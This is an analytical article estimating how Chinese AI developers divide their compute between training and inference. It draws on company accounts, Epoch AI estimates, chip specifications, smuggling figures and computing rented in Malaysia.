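These accounts may become harder to interpret as the companies change how they pay for computing. MiniMax's property and equipment grew from $1.6 million to $74.9 million in the first half of 2026. The company doesn't explain what it bought, but if it bought servers, some of its computing costs will appear gradually as depreciation. Z.ai's prepayments, mainly for computing services, rose from 0.12 billion yuan to 1.24 billion and, like Tencent's, have not yet been counted as expenses.

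### How Epoch AI estimates the cost of final training runs

Neither company reports how much of its R&D compute went to final training runs. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated this by comparing each company's R&D compute bill with the likely cost of training the models it released.

Denain and Wu first matched each company's spending to the models it released over a period starting one quarter later, because developers pay for computing some months before a model comes out. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025.

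Next, they took the number of arithmetic operations needed to train each model from Epoch AI's database. Where a developer had published too little for a precise figure, they used a range. They then converted operations into dollars:

*Cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

The part in parentheses is the number of operations a chip completes in an hour, so dividing by it gives the number of chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume that both companies trained on Nvidia H800s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. They use a higher speed for MiniMax-M2, the one model trained in a faster 8-bit format. They assume that chips run at 15–35% of peak speed during pre-training and during post-training on example answers, and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00.

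At 25% utilization, an H800 completes about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $6.7 million. Across the ranges, the cost would vary from $3.6 million under the most favorable assumptions to $16.9 million, nearly five times as much, under the least favorable.

To reflect this uncertainty, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each repetition used the same price and utilization assumptions for every model. This is sensible, since a company probably pays similar prices for all its runs, but it means that errors in these assumptions don't average out across models.

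Reinforcement learning has the least certain cost. Chips achieve a lower share of their peak speed when they generate rollouts, so each operation costs more. The article's main text gives a range of 5–20% for this share, known as utilization, while its appendix gives 1–10%. The geometric midpoint of the appendix's range is about a third of the main text's, which would make reinforcement learning about three times as expensive.

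This matters more for recent models. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2 and differs only in the scale of its post-training, which took one month. An estimate of that upgrade's cost would depend almost entirely on the utilization assumed for post-training.

### Final runs as a share of R&D compute

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They put total R&D compute spending at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai.

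The $141 million total for MiniMax is probably a mistake in the text. It matches the company's spending in calendar 2024, but MiniMax's listing document implies about $180 million for the 12 months that Denain and Wu say they used. They probably used the larger figure in their calculation. They estimate that one model, Hailuo 02, cost $18 million and accounted for about 40% of spending on final training runs, which puts all the final runs at about $45 million. That is 25% of $180 million but 32% of $141 million, and 25% is closer to their published share. If they did divide by $141 million, the correct share would be about 18%.

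Hailuo 02 generates video, so it isn't a general-purpose frontier model. Its cost is also very uncertain, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Excluding those of the Hailuo models, final runs make up 12.2% of MiniMax's R&D compute, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The total still includes the experiments used to develop the video models, so this figure understates the share for MiniMax's other models. Even so, it is the more useful figure for estimating how much of the company's compute goes to final runs of general-purpose models.

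Z.ai's 12.3% may be too high, because the $216 million covers only outside computing services and the company also owns and leases some equipment. If that equipment added 20% to its R&D compute, the share would fall to about 10%. The $216 million is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending, which puts Z.ai's R&D compute at $183 million in the first half of 2025 alone. That would leave only $33 million for the second half of 2024, which looks too low. Z.ai's total research spending in 2024 was about 2.2 billion yuan (roughly $300 million), judging from the growth rate in CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026).

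Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy methods that others have tested. Data from three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax's 22.6% seemed to fit the idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to use in training. But Z.ai's share is close to the 9.6% that Denain and Wu give for OpenAI in 2024, and so is MiniMax's without video.

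If the 2025 shares still held in the first half of 2026, Z.ai spent about 0.2 billion yuan on final training runs, or 9% of its combined bill for R&D compute and serving customers. For MiniMax, the share is about 16% with video models and 9% without them. Z.ai announced that inference now costs more than training, but according to its accounts, it spent less than half as much on serving customers as on all R&D compute. Both can be true if "training" means only final runs, because Z.ai spent about three times as much on serving customers as on its estimated final runs.

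### How American companies compare

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Inference was 29% of the total, almost the same share as at MiniMax and Z.ai in early 2026. In 2025, OpenAI spent roughly equal amounts on R&D compute and inference. Its total spending on cloud computing that year was $16 billion, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI.

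These figures imply that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion, while its share of total compute spending fell from 71% to about 50%. A company can therefore spend much more on research even as research takes up a smaller share of its computing budget. A growing share of inference in Chinese computing could simply mean that more people are using the models.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Inference was therefore 40% of the total, which is between OpenAI's shares for the two years. The figures come from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from Anthropic's revenue and gross margin, assuming that all of Anthropic's direct costs were for computing.

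Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that computing cost Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined. It leaves out OpenAI because reports on that company's finances are less clear.

Chinese and American developers therefore both have a large inference share, but the American ones spend more money. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, nearly three times what MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in the year to September 2025.

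Google and Meta are more like Alibaba and Tencent, because they own large numbers of chips and run many other businesses. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud division. That includes running Gemini models for business customers and renting chips to companies such as Anthropic, so some of it trains other developers' frontier models. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work, including inference for cloud customers, takes slightly less than half of Google's total.

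In mid-2025, Meta's split between frontier AI and recommendation was roughly even. The company has since prioritized frontier AI more and signed large deals to rent computing power, so frontier AI's share has probably grown.

Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing, all American, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they divided their computing as OpenAI did in 2024, with half going to R&D and a tenth of that to final training runs, those runs used less than 3% of the world total. A similarly small share in China would not show that its companies were neglecting frontier training.

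### Whether the ratios apply to hyperscalers

MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about 4.4 billion yuan on computing in the first half of 2026, converted at the exchange rate in Z.ai's announcement. Alibaba's capex was 118 billion yuan in the two quarters to September. Any conclusion about China's total AI spending therefore depends on whether ratios from two small companies also hold at much larger ones.

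MiniMax's split between R&D compute and inference almost certainly doesn't carry over to a hyperscaler, because inference costs grow with every user, while the cost of developing a model depends little on how many people will use it. MiniMax's consumer apps had direct costs of $36.2 million in the first nine months of 2025, or about 15 cents per monthly user per month. At that rate, an app with 300 million monthly users would cost about $525 million a year to run. Its owner would need to spend about $2 billion a year on R&D compute for inference to be 21% of the total, as it is at MiniMax. A hyperscaler's cost per user could be quite different, since MiniMax's apps include video generation, which is expensive, and a larger company may run its models more efficiently.

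Hyperscalers also use their chips for advertising, recommendations and cloud customers, which leaves a smaller share for their own models. Some of the cloud customers' work may itself be model development. MiniMax bought $58.3 million of services from Alibaba's cloud business in the first nine months of 2025, nearly a third of what it spent on computing for training and inference. Across all its suppliers, 79% of that computing spending went to R&D. If Alibaba's other AI-lab customers have similar needs, a good part of what they pay Alibaba is for developing models.

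A company that owns its chips can use them for research overnight, as DeepSeek has done, for little more than the cost of power, whereas a developer that rents chips pays for every hour at a rate that includes the owner's electricity and profit. Research could therefore take up a larger share of chip time at a hyperscaler than the spending ratios at MiniMax and Z.ai suggest.

The share of R&D compute spent on final training runs is more likely to apply to other companies, because it depends on how researchers develop models and not on how many customers a company has. The largest share among the three companies was only a little more than twice the smallest, even though OpenAI's R&D compute budget was more than 20 times as large as either Chinese developer's. If Alibaba's labs spent 4.9 billion yuan on R&D compute in the September quarter, the higher of the two illustrative figures above,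 and 12% to 23% of that went to final runs, those runs would have cost 0.6 to 1.1 billion yuan.

That estimate is tentative because OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai are all specialist developers that rent most of their computing, and no comparable estimate exists for a lab inside a company that owns its chips. Such a lab might run more experiments because spare machines are cheap to use. It might also release more models, which would raise the share for final runs.

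### Further disclosures

Prospectuses for planned mainland listings could provide the separate figures for R&D compute that are missing from the interim reports. In June 2026, Z.ai was planning to raise 15 billion yuan through a second listing in Shanghai, mainly to develop models, according to Caixin Global (2026). MiniMax was also preparing to list on the mainland, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

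Both companies have also raised enough money to change their spending considerably. In July, Z.ai sold new shares in Hong Kong for about 27 billion yuan, roughly 12 times its estimated computing costs for the first half of the year. In the same month, MiniMax raised about HK$16 billion from shares and convertible bonds. If they spend much of this on training bigger models, the R&D share of their computing could rise again, even as inference keeps growing.

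## What the mix of chips shows

MiniMax and Z.ai are too small to show how Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance use their machines, but the kinds of chips Chinese companies buy offer another clue. Some accelerators are much better at serving users than at pre-training. If those make up most of the purchases, that would suggest, but not prove, that most of the money goes to inference.

### Why some chips suit training and others inference

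To run a model, a chip has to read the weights from its memory and then calculate with them. Which step takes longer depends on how many tokens the chip processes each time it reads the weights.

In pre-training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once and uses each weight many times after fetching it, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it works. The first stage of inference, called prefill, is similar because the whole prompt is available from the start. The second stage, decode, produces the answer one token at a time, and the chip must read the weights again for every token, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

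Memory size matters as well, because the chips serving a model have to hold its weights and a record of each conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer. Nvidia's H200 is no faster at arithmetic than the H100 but has 76% more memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* describes the extra memory as most useful for long conversations.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed relative to H100 | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Operations per byte read |
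|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100% | 80 | 3.35 | 590 |
| Nvidia H200 | 100% | 141 | 4.8 | 410 |
| Nvidia H20 | 15% | 96 | 4.0 | 74 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 77% | 128 | 3.2 | about 470 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 51% | 128 | 1.6 | 625 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 51% | 96 or 144 | 4.0 | 250 |

The last column shows each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by its memory bandwidth. Chips with a high ratio are suited to pre-training and prefill, and those with a low ratio to decode. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, according to Epoch AI, and its ratio is higher than the H100's. Because prefill and decode are both stages of inference, the label "inference chip" covers chips with opposite strengths.

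Pre-training also depends on the links between chips, which are always slower than a chip's own memory. Eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips can read a combined 64 terabytes per second from memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes per second with one another, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Splitting the same work among more, weaker chips sends more data over these slower links.

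Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, and a system of 8,192 is due at the end of 2026. In the larger system, distant chips communicate through shared parts of the network, so performance will depend heavily on how well software places related work on nearby chips.

Software is Huawei's other weakness. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) says that Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has had many more years of refinement than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers describe as unstable and poorly documented. It also says that Chinese chips often have defects. Crashes and defects do more damage in pre-training, where one failed chip can hold up thousands of others, than in inference, where a failed chip interrupts only the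 requests it was handling. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

### The H20, a small chip or a large one

The H20 is the clearest example of a chip suited to inference. Nvidia designed it for China after the United States tightened its limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has 4.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion of these operations a second but has 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth, a figure that Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* takes from Nvidia's datasheets.

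Chinese customers bought about 1,495,352 H20s before the United States restricted sales in April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The number of H100s that this equals depends on what one measures:

*By arithmetic: 1,495,352 × (296 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 224,000*

*By memory bandwidth: 1,495,352 × (4.0 ÷ 3.35) ≈ 1.79 million*

The second figure is eight times the first. (Nvidia's own specifications can make the H20 look weaker still. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations for the H200, which assumes that the chip can skip half the calculations. Comparing the H20's ordinary speed with that figure would give 7.5% instead of 15%.)

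The H20's value for inference depends on the situation, so neither figure fits every case. Suppose a model has 40 billion weights of one byte each. An H20 can read all of them 100 times a second and an H100 about 84 times, so a single user would get answers about 19% faster from the H20. This is close to the advantage of more than 20% that *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported for language-model inference.

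But operators normally serve many users at once, and the chip reads the weights once to generate a token for each of them. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 80 billion operations for this model. The H20 can do enough arithmetic for 3,700 tokens a second, a limit it reaches with about 37 users. The H100 reaches its limit with about 295 users, when it generates nearly seven times as many tokens a second as an H20. Real systems also have to read the record of each user's conversation, which favors the H20, especially when conversations are long. The H20 is therefore very good at some kinds of inference and mediocre at others.

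The H20 can also train models. Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* lists its link speed as 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's. A developer would need nearly seven times as many H20s as H100s for the same peak arithmetic, which makes a large pre-training run expensive and hard to manage but doesn't rule it out.

### What China has

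ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published its count of China's AI chips in April 2026. It added up sales, estimated smuggling and domestic production, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About 1 million of this is capacity that Chinese companies can use in other countries. The rest is in China:

| Chips in China | Number | H100e | Share of H100e |
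|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1.50 million | 224,000 | 12% |
| Other legal Nvidia and AMD chips | 0.47 million | 239,000 | 13% |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | about 0.38 million | 452,000 | 25% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.25 million | 701,000 | 39% |
| Other Chinese chips | 1.20 million | 204,000 | 11% |
| Total | 4.8 million | 1.82 million | 100% |

The largest suppliers in the last group are Alibaba's T-Head (470,000 chips), Baidu's Kunlunxin (200,000) and Cambricon (170,000). ChinaTalk is most confident about the legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings show their sales. Its estimate for all domestic chips ranges from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, mainly because their real speed is uncertain.

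A reader of the article pointed to an official speech that puts China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from ChinaTalk's total for chips in China. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 800,000.

Each chip's share of the total depends on what is measured. H20s provide about a quarter of the combined arithmetic speed of China's H20s, Ascend 910Bs and Ascend 910Cs, but two-thirds of their memory bandwidth.

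The simplest way to estimate the training share from the table is to assume that the H20 and all Chinese chips do inference, while Nvidia's other chips do training. The training chips come to about 669,000 H100e, or 37% of the total. But two-thirds of that comes from smuggled chips, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates. The first starts with the about 282,000 H100e that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, which gives about 700,000 H100e.

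Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes more chips (about 466,000, against 378,000) and partly because it assumes that more of them were Nvidia's newer and faster B200s and B300s. The simple training share would vary from 31% to 61% across Epoch AI's range alone.

Newer reporting suggests that the low end of that range may be too low. The Information found that a network of companies connected to Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-center firm, had helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* (2026). Epoch AI's list of cases included only 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. Epoch AI's central estimate doesn't necessarily need to rise by the full difference, because it already allows for undetected smuggling. The US Department of Justice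 is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), but no court has tested the allegations yet.

It is also unclear how many smuggled chips work in large training clusters. Nvidia won't service them, and ChinaTalk notes that outsiders don't know how well other engineers can repair them.

### What 2026 has added

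Domestic production is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100e, which is more than all the Ascend capacity in ChinaTalk's count. Half are 950PRs, about 430,000 are 910Cs, and about 320,000 are 950DTs. Huawei planned to start making the 950DT only late in the year, so many of those chips probably won't be in use until 2027. The estimate excludes other Chinese chipmakers, which are also expanding.

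Legal Nvidia sales to China briefly resumed. In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that it was assuming no data-center chip revenue from China in the following quarter. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the three months to October 25, and in November it said shipments had stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The licensed chips are from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips. The US had approved sales to ten companies, and several large internet companies had reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each, which roughly fits that estimate.

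A much larger number of chips, about 600,000 H200s, are in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing has withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). They would add 600,000 H100e, equal to a third of the total stock in ChinaTalk's table.

### What buyers use the chips for

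Alibaba has given the most detail about how it allocates different chips. In November 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was already training the next generation of Qwen on its own T-Head chips, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power as AI Chip Production*. Wu expects the chips to fully support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027. T-Head's best chips will go first to model development at Alibaba and its closest partners. For inference, Alibaba will buy a wider variety of chips, including some from other Chinese makers.

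This contradicts the assumption that Chinese chips do only inference. The T-Head chips in ChinaTalk's count average 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, the same as an H20, so anyone sorting them by speed would have put them all under inference. The chips that now train Qwen may well be newer and faster. Wu expects T-Head to provide the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, and domestic chips to drive the growth of its cloud revenue. Many T-Head chips will therefore have to serve customers, so Wu's plan doesn't mean that most of them will go to training.

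NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2* says Tencent buys training chips mainly from Enflame and inference chips mainly from Cambricon, and that Chinese makers' share of its purchases should rise above 65%. The article attributes this to unnamed industry surveys, so it is weak evidence. If Tencent does divide its suppliers this way, the value of its orders from each company would show fairly directly how it splits its spending between training and inference, but the article doesn't give those values.

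Chip speeds would not have shown this division either, because Enflame, the reported training supplier, makes slower chips than Cambricon. In ChinaTalk's count, Enflame's chips average about 19% of an H100's arithmetic speed and Cambricon's about 26%, across old and new products. The arrangement appears to be recent. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman wrote that Tencent and ByteDance planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

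ByteDance seems to be buying from any chipmaker that can supply it. Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that it had bought tens of thousands of chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Shanghai firm, and was in talks with other second-tier makers. This was a large order for Iluvatar, which had shipped only about 53,000 chips to all its customers by mid-2025. The sources didn't say what ByteDance would use the chips for, though Liu links the company's search for suppliers to the gap that Nvidia left.

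*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) provides more varied evidence, from openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. One ByteDance post is for an engineer to speed up inference with CUDA and another Nvidia software library, which shows that the company still serves users from Nvidia chips. Another gives preference to people who have optimized training or inference on chips such as Huawei's and Cambricon's. Z.ai says in one post that it trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Chinese chips.

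Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. They allow for two exceptions, post-training large models and training small ones. GLM-Image, with 16 billion weights, is probably a tenth to a hundredth the size of the labs' largest models. Job advertisements show that a company does a certain kind of work but not how many chips it uses, so one ByteDance opening could relate to a thousand chips or a hundred thousand.

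DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot have posted jobs for people to build, buy or run data centers. If these plans go ahead, more of the capital spending on hardware for their models, including for training, will appear in their own accounts and less in those of the cloud companies they rent from.

### Whether inference chips mean inference spending

Prices support the view that companies bought the H20 mainly for inference. Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, or about $12,000 each, according to Epoch AI. At that price, matching the arithmetic speed of one H100 cost about $80,000, nearly twice the H100's original price of $44,000, while matching its memory bandwidth cost only about $10,000. Companies presumably bought 1.5 million H20s because they expected to do a lot of decode, for which the chip was very good value, rather than pre-training, for which it was poor value.

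But decode is also part of developing models, since generating rollouts takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning. Spare H20s could generate the rollouts while faster chips update the weights. That work would count as R&D compute, even though decode is what the H20 does best.

Generating synthetic data could take even more computing power. ByteDance's model team, Seed, estimates that leading foreign labs may pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). Developers reject most synthetic output, so they may have to generate about 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion usable ones.

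As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and generating text takes about two. With models of the same size, generating 1,000 trillion tokens would take about two-thirds more arithmetic than training on 200 trillion. A developer can reduce the arithmetic by using a smaller model to generate the data. Even so, a company pursuing Seed's approach could use a very large number of inference chips without serving any customers.

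Chinese companies have also started to pre-train models on chips that outsiders associate with inference. Yicai Global reports that ByteDance has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. ByteDance describes the work as preparation for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese processors, which suggests that its biggest models still train on other hardware. The company didn't say which chips it used or how many.

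Training on Chinese chips is fairly new. Over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Blablová and Rahman's data were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, appeared in January 2024. The training runs that Huawei had made public by mid-2025 used only several thousand chips each. Citic Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expects domestic chips to meet the training and inference needs of more large models in 2027. If that happens, it will be even harder to tell from a purchase order whether a Chinese chip is meant for training or inference.

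Much of the recent software work for Chinese chips is still aimed at inference. In November 2026, DeepSeek released code for Huawei's Ascend 950 that reached up to 98.5% of the chip's theoretical peak in one important operation during prefill. That figure covers only one operation, so the chip may run a whole model less efficiently. MiniMax has deployed its latest model on Chinese chips. Both examples fit Wu and colleagues' guess that inference is the more common use.

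A more basic problem is that purchases show what buyers want only if they have a choice. Between late 2023 and April 2025, the H20 was the main Nvidia data-center chip that Chinese companies could legally buy in large numbers. A lab that wanted H100s for pre-training could buy H20s instead, use Chinese chips, rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. Huawei's product range reflects shortages too. Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, one stage of inference, largely because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory, so it used a slower, more plentiful kind and kept the scarce memory for the 950DT. The 950PR makes up half of Huawei's output in 2026.

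The H200s stored in Hong Kong show how much supply can distort the comparison. Nvidia chips other than the H20 made up 37% of the capacity in ChinaTalk's table. Adding Huawei's 2026 output and about 100,000 licensed H200s, and ignoring new smuggling and other Chinese makers, lowers their share to about 27%. If Beijing let in the 600,000 stored H200s, the share would rise to about 40%. An estimate of training's share based on chip type would then rise by about half, even if no company changed its plans.

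## Computing rented outside China

Chinese companies can't currently access the H200s in Hong Kong, but they have used Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere by renting them from foreign owners. Rented hardware doesn't count toward the Chinese company's capex. If companies rent abroad mainly to train models, inference will make up a larger share of their domestic capex than of their total computing.

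Suppose a company's data centers in China cost 80 billion yuan a year, with the price of the hardware spread over its working life, and a fifth of that, 16 billion, goes to training. The company also rents machines in Malaysia for 20 billion yuan a year and uses them only for training. Training's share is then 20% in the Chinese data centers and 36% across all the company's computing. If the Malaysian machines only served overseas users, the overall share would be 16%, slightly below the domestic figure.

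Large spending on rented computing can be missing from a company's capex, as with a contract that Oracle, the American software and cloud company, has reportedly signed with Tencent. *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Tencent will pay $7 billion over five years for about 100,000 accelerators in Southeast Asia, with about 30% upfront. Neither company has confirmed it. The $7 billion (about 47 billion yuan) is more than half of Tencent's capex in the third quarter, but little or none of it would normally count as Tencent's capex. Oracle would record the purchase of the machines, and Tencent would record its costs as prepayments, running costs or leases.

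The upfront part is $2.1 billion, or about 14 billion yuan. If Tencent paid it before the end of September, it made up about a sixth of the quarter's prepayments for computing. The rest must have gone to other contracts, in China or abroad.

### Why companies rent instead of buying

A Chinese company can't avoid US export controls by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US license to send advanced chips to a company anywhere if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But an American or Malaysian data-center company could buy the chips and let a Chinese customer use them remotely.

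The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restated the license requirement in May 2026. In the same guidance, BIS (2026) told genuine data-center operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not have to stop their existing activities. Renting therefore remained the easier way to use large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips, though its legal standing was never entirely settled.

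### The known sites

Much of the rented capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. American and Chinese technology companies have invested billions there and elsewhere in Malaysia. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes the projects as a test of the limits of US chip restrictions.

The largest known site is the one Oracle runs for ByteDance, which SemiAnalysis reports is Oracle's biggest customer. According to one forecast, their largest cluster, in Southeast Asia and presumably the one in Johor, would reach the equivalent of about 250,000 Nvidia B300s by summer 2026. If each B300 equals 2.5 H100e, ChinaTalk's figure for the similar B200, the cluster would have about 625,000 H100e, or about a third of the 1.82 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

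Power capacity offers a rough check on the forecast. Johor had 1,110 megawatts of data-center capacity in operation in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield in 虎嗅网's *柔佛数据中心在运容量亚太第一* (2026). If each B300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, ByteDance's 250,000 would need 500 megawatts, nearly half of the state's operating capacity. This is possible, since only 0.7% of the capacity was vacant, but it would leave surprisingly little for everyone else. The cluster may well be smaller than the forecast, or spread over more than one place.

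If all 100,000 accelerators in the Tencent contract ran for the full five years, Tencent would pay about $1.60 per chip-hour. A B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent in late November, according to an index cited with The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Long contracts are cheaper than short ones, but probably not by that much. The low price could mean that the chips are older than B300s, that Oracle will install them gradually, or that the reported numbers are wrong. If the chips are similar to H100s, the contract adds about 100,000 H100e, compared with 250,000 if they are B300s.

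Less is known about Alibaba's use of rented chips. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, says a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL, but The Business Times doesn't give the number of chips. ChinaTalk cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance has worked with Nvidia through another provider, Aolani Cloud.

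### How much there is in total

ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies can remotely use 1.026 million H100 equivalents of foreign computing capacity in total, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The median is more than a third of ChinaTalk's total for China.

ChinaTalk gave each known cluster a range of possible sizes. The ranges were wide for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and narrower for a few sites with confirmed chip counts, such as those of the Chinese company INF Tech. For data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, it based the ranges on tender documents and press reports. It then added up the sizes, multiplied the total by another uncertain number to account for undiscovered rentals, and repeated the calculation many times with different values.

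The ByteDance cluster is the biggest variable in this calculation, and the multiplier is mostly a guess. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would say. It has even less information about smaller firms that specialize in renting out AI chips, though it has heard many stories of Chinese customers approaching these firms.

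Another author's range is much wider than ChinaTalk's, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The two minimums are close, presumably because the same few large clusters make up most of the capacity that can be documented. Both are also low by now. If the ByteDance cluster did reach 625,000 H100e, it alone would exceed ChinaTalk's minimum, and the other author's minimum would leave only 45,000 H100e for all other rentals.

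The upper ends differ by a factor of five, and public records don't limit how much undiscovered capacity an estimate can assume. Chinese companies are very unlikely to be using 9 million H100e. Even if all of it came from B300s, the chips would need about 7 gigawatts, more than three times the combined operating data center capacity of Johor and Singapore, according to Cushman & Wakefield's figures. It would also be nearly half of the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. That figure makes more sense as a limit on what Chinese companies could conceivably rent. ChinaTalk's range is a better guide to what they do rent, although it dates from April and leaves out capacity added since.

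Uncertainty about how companies use this capacity matters as much as uncertainty about its size. The table uses ChinaTalk's central figures, assumes that 10% of the computing in China goes to developing models, and varies only the use of the chips outside China.

| Share of foreign capacity used to develop models | Model development as a share of all capacity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 25% | 15% |
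| 50% | 24% |
| 100% | 42% |

The domestic share is 10% in every row, so even a perfect breakdown of Chinese capex would leave most of this range open.

### Training models or serving overseas users

Chinese companies with foreign customers would want computing sites abroad even if they could buy any chip they liked in China. ByteDance has to choose videos and advertisements for TikTok's users around the world. Alibaba has sold cloud services from Kuala Lumpur since 2017. It opened a second Malaysian cloud region, in Johor, in June 2026 and has since added a third data center there, its sixth in the country, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026).

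This must account for some of the capacity, but it doesn't explain why a company would rent so many of the most advanced chips when cheaper ones can serve many users well. Tencent's executives have also said, according to Patrizio, that the company will use newly acquired computing first to train larger models and then for inference, and that Tencent Cloud may eventually sell what is left over. The statement covers all new capacity, not only the Oracle contract, but it gives an order of priority that the company's accounts do not.

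Companies have another reason to train abroad because most of the chips they can buy legally in China are poorly suited to pre-training. Data centers in Malaysia could offer current Nvidia chips in one place, with full manufacturer support. It would make sense for a company with access to computing in both countries to do its largest training runs abroad and serve Chinese users from China.

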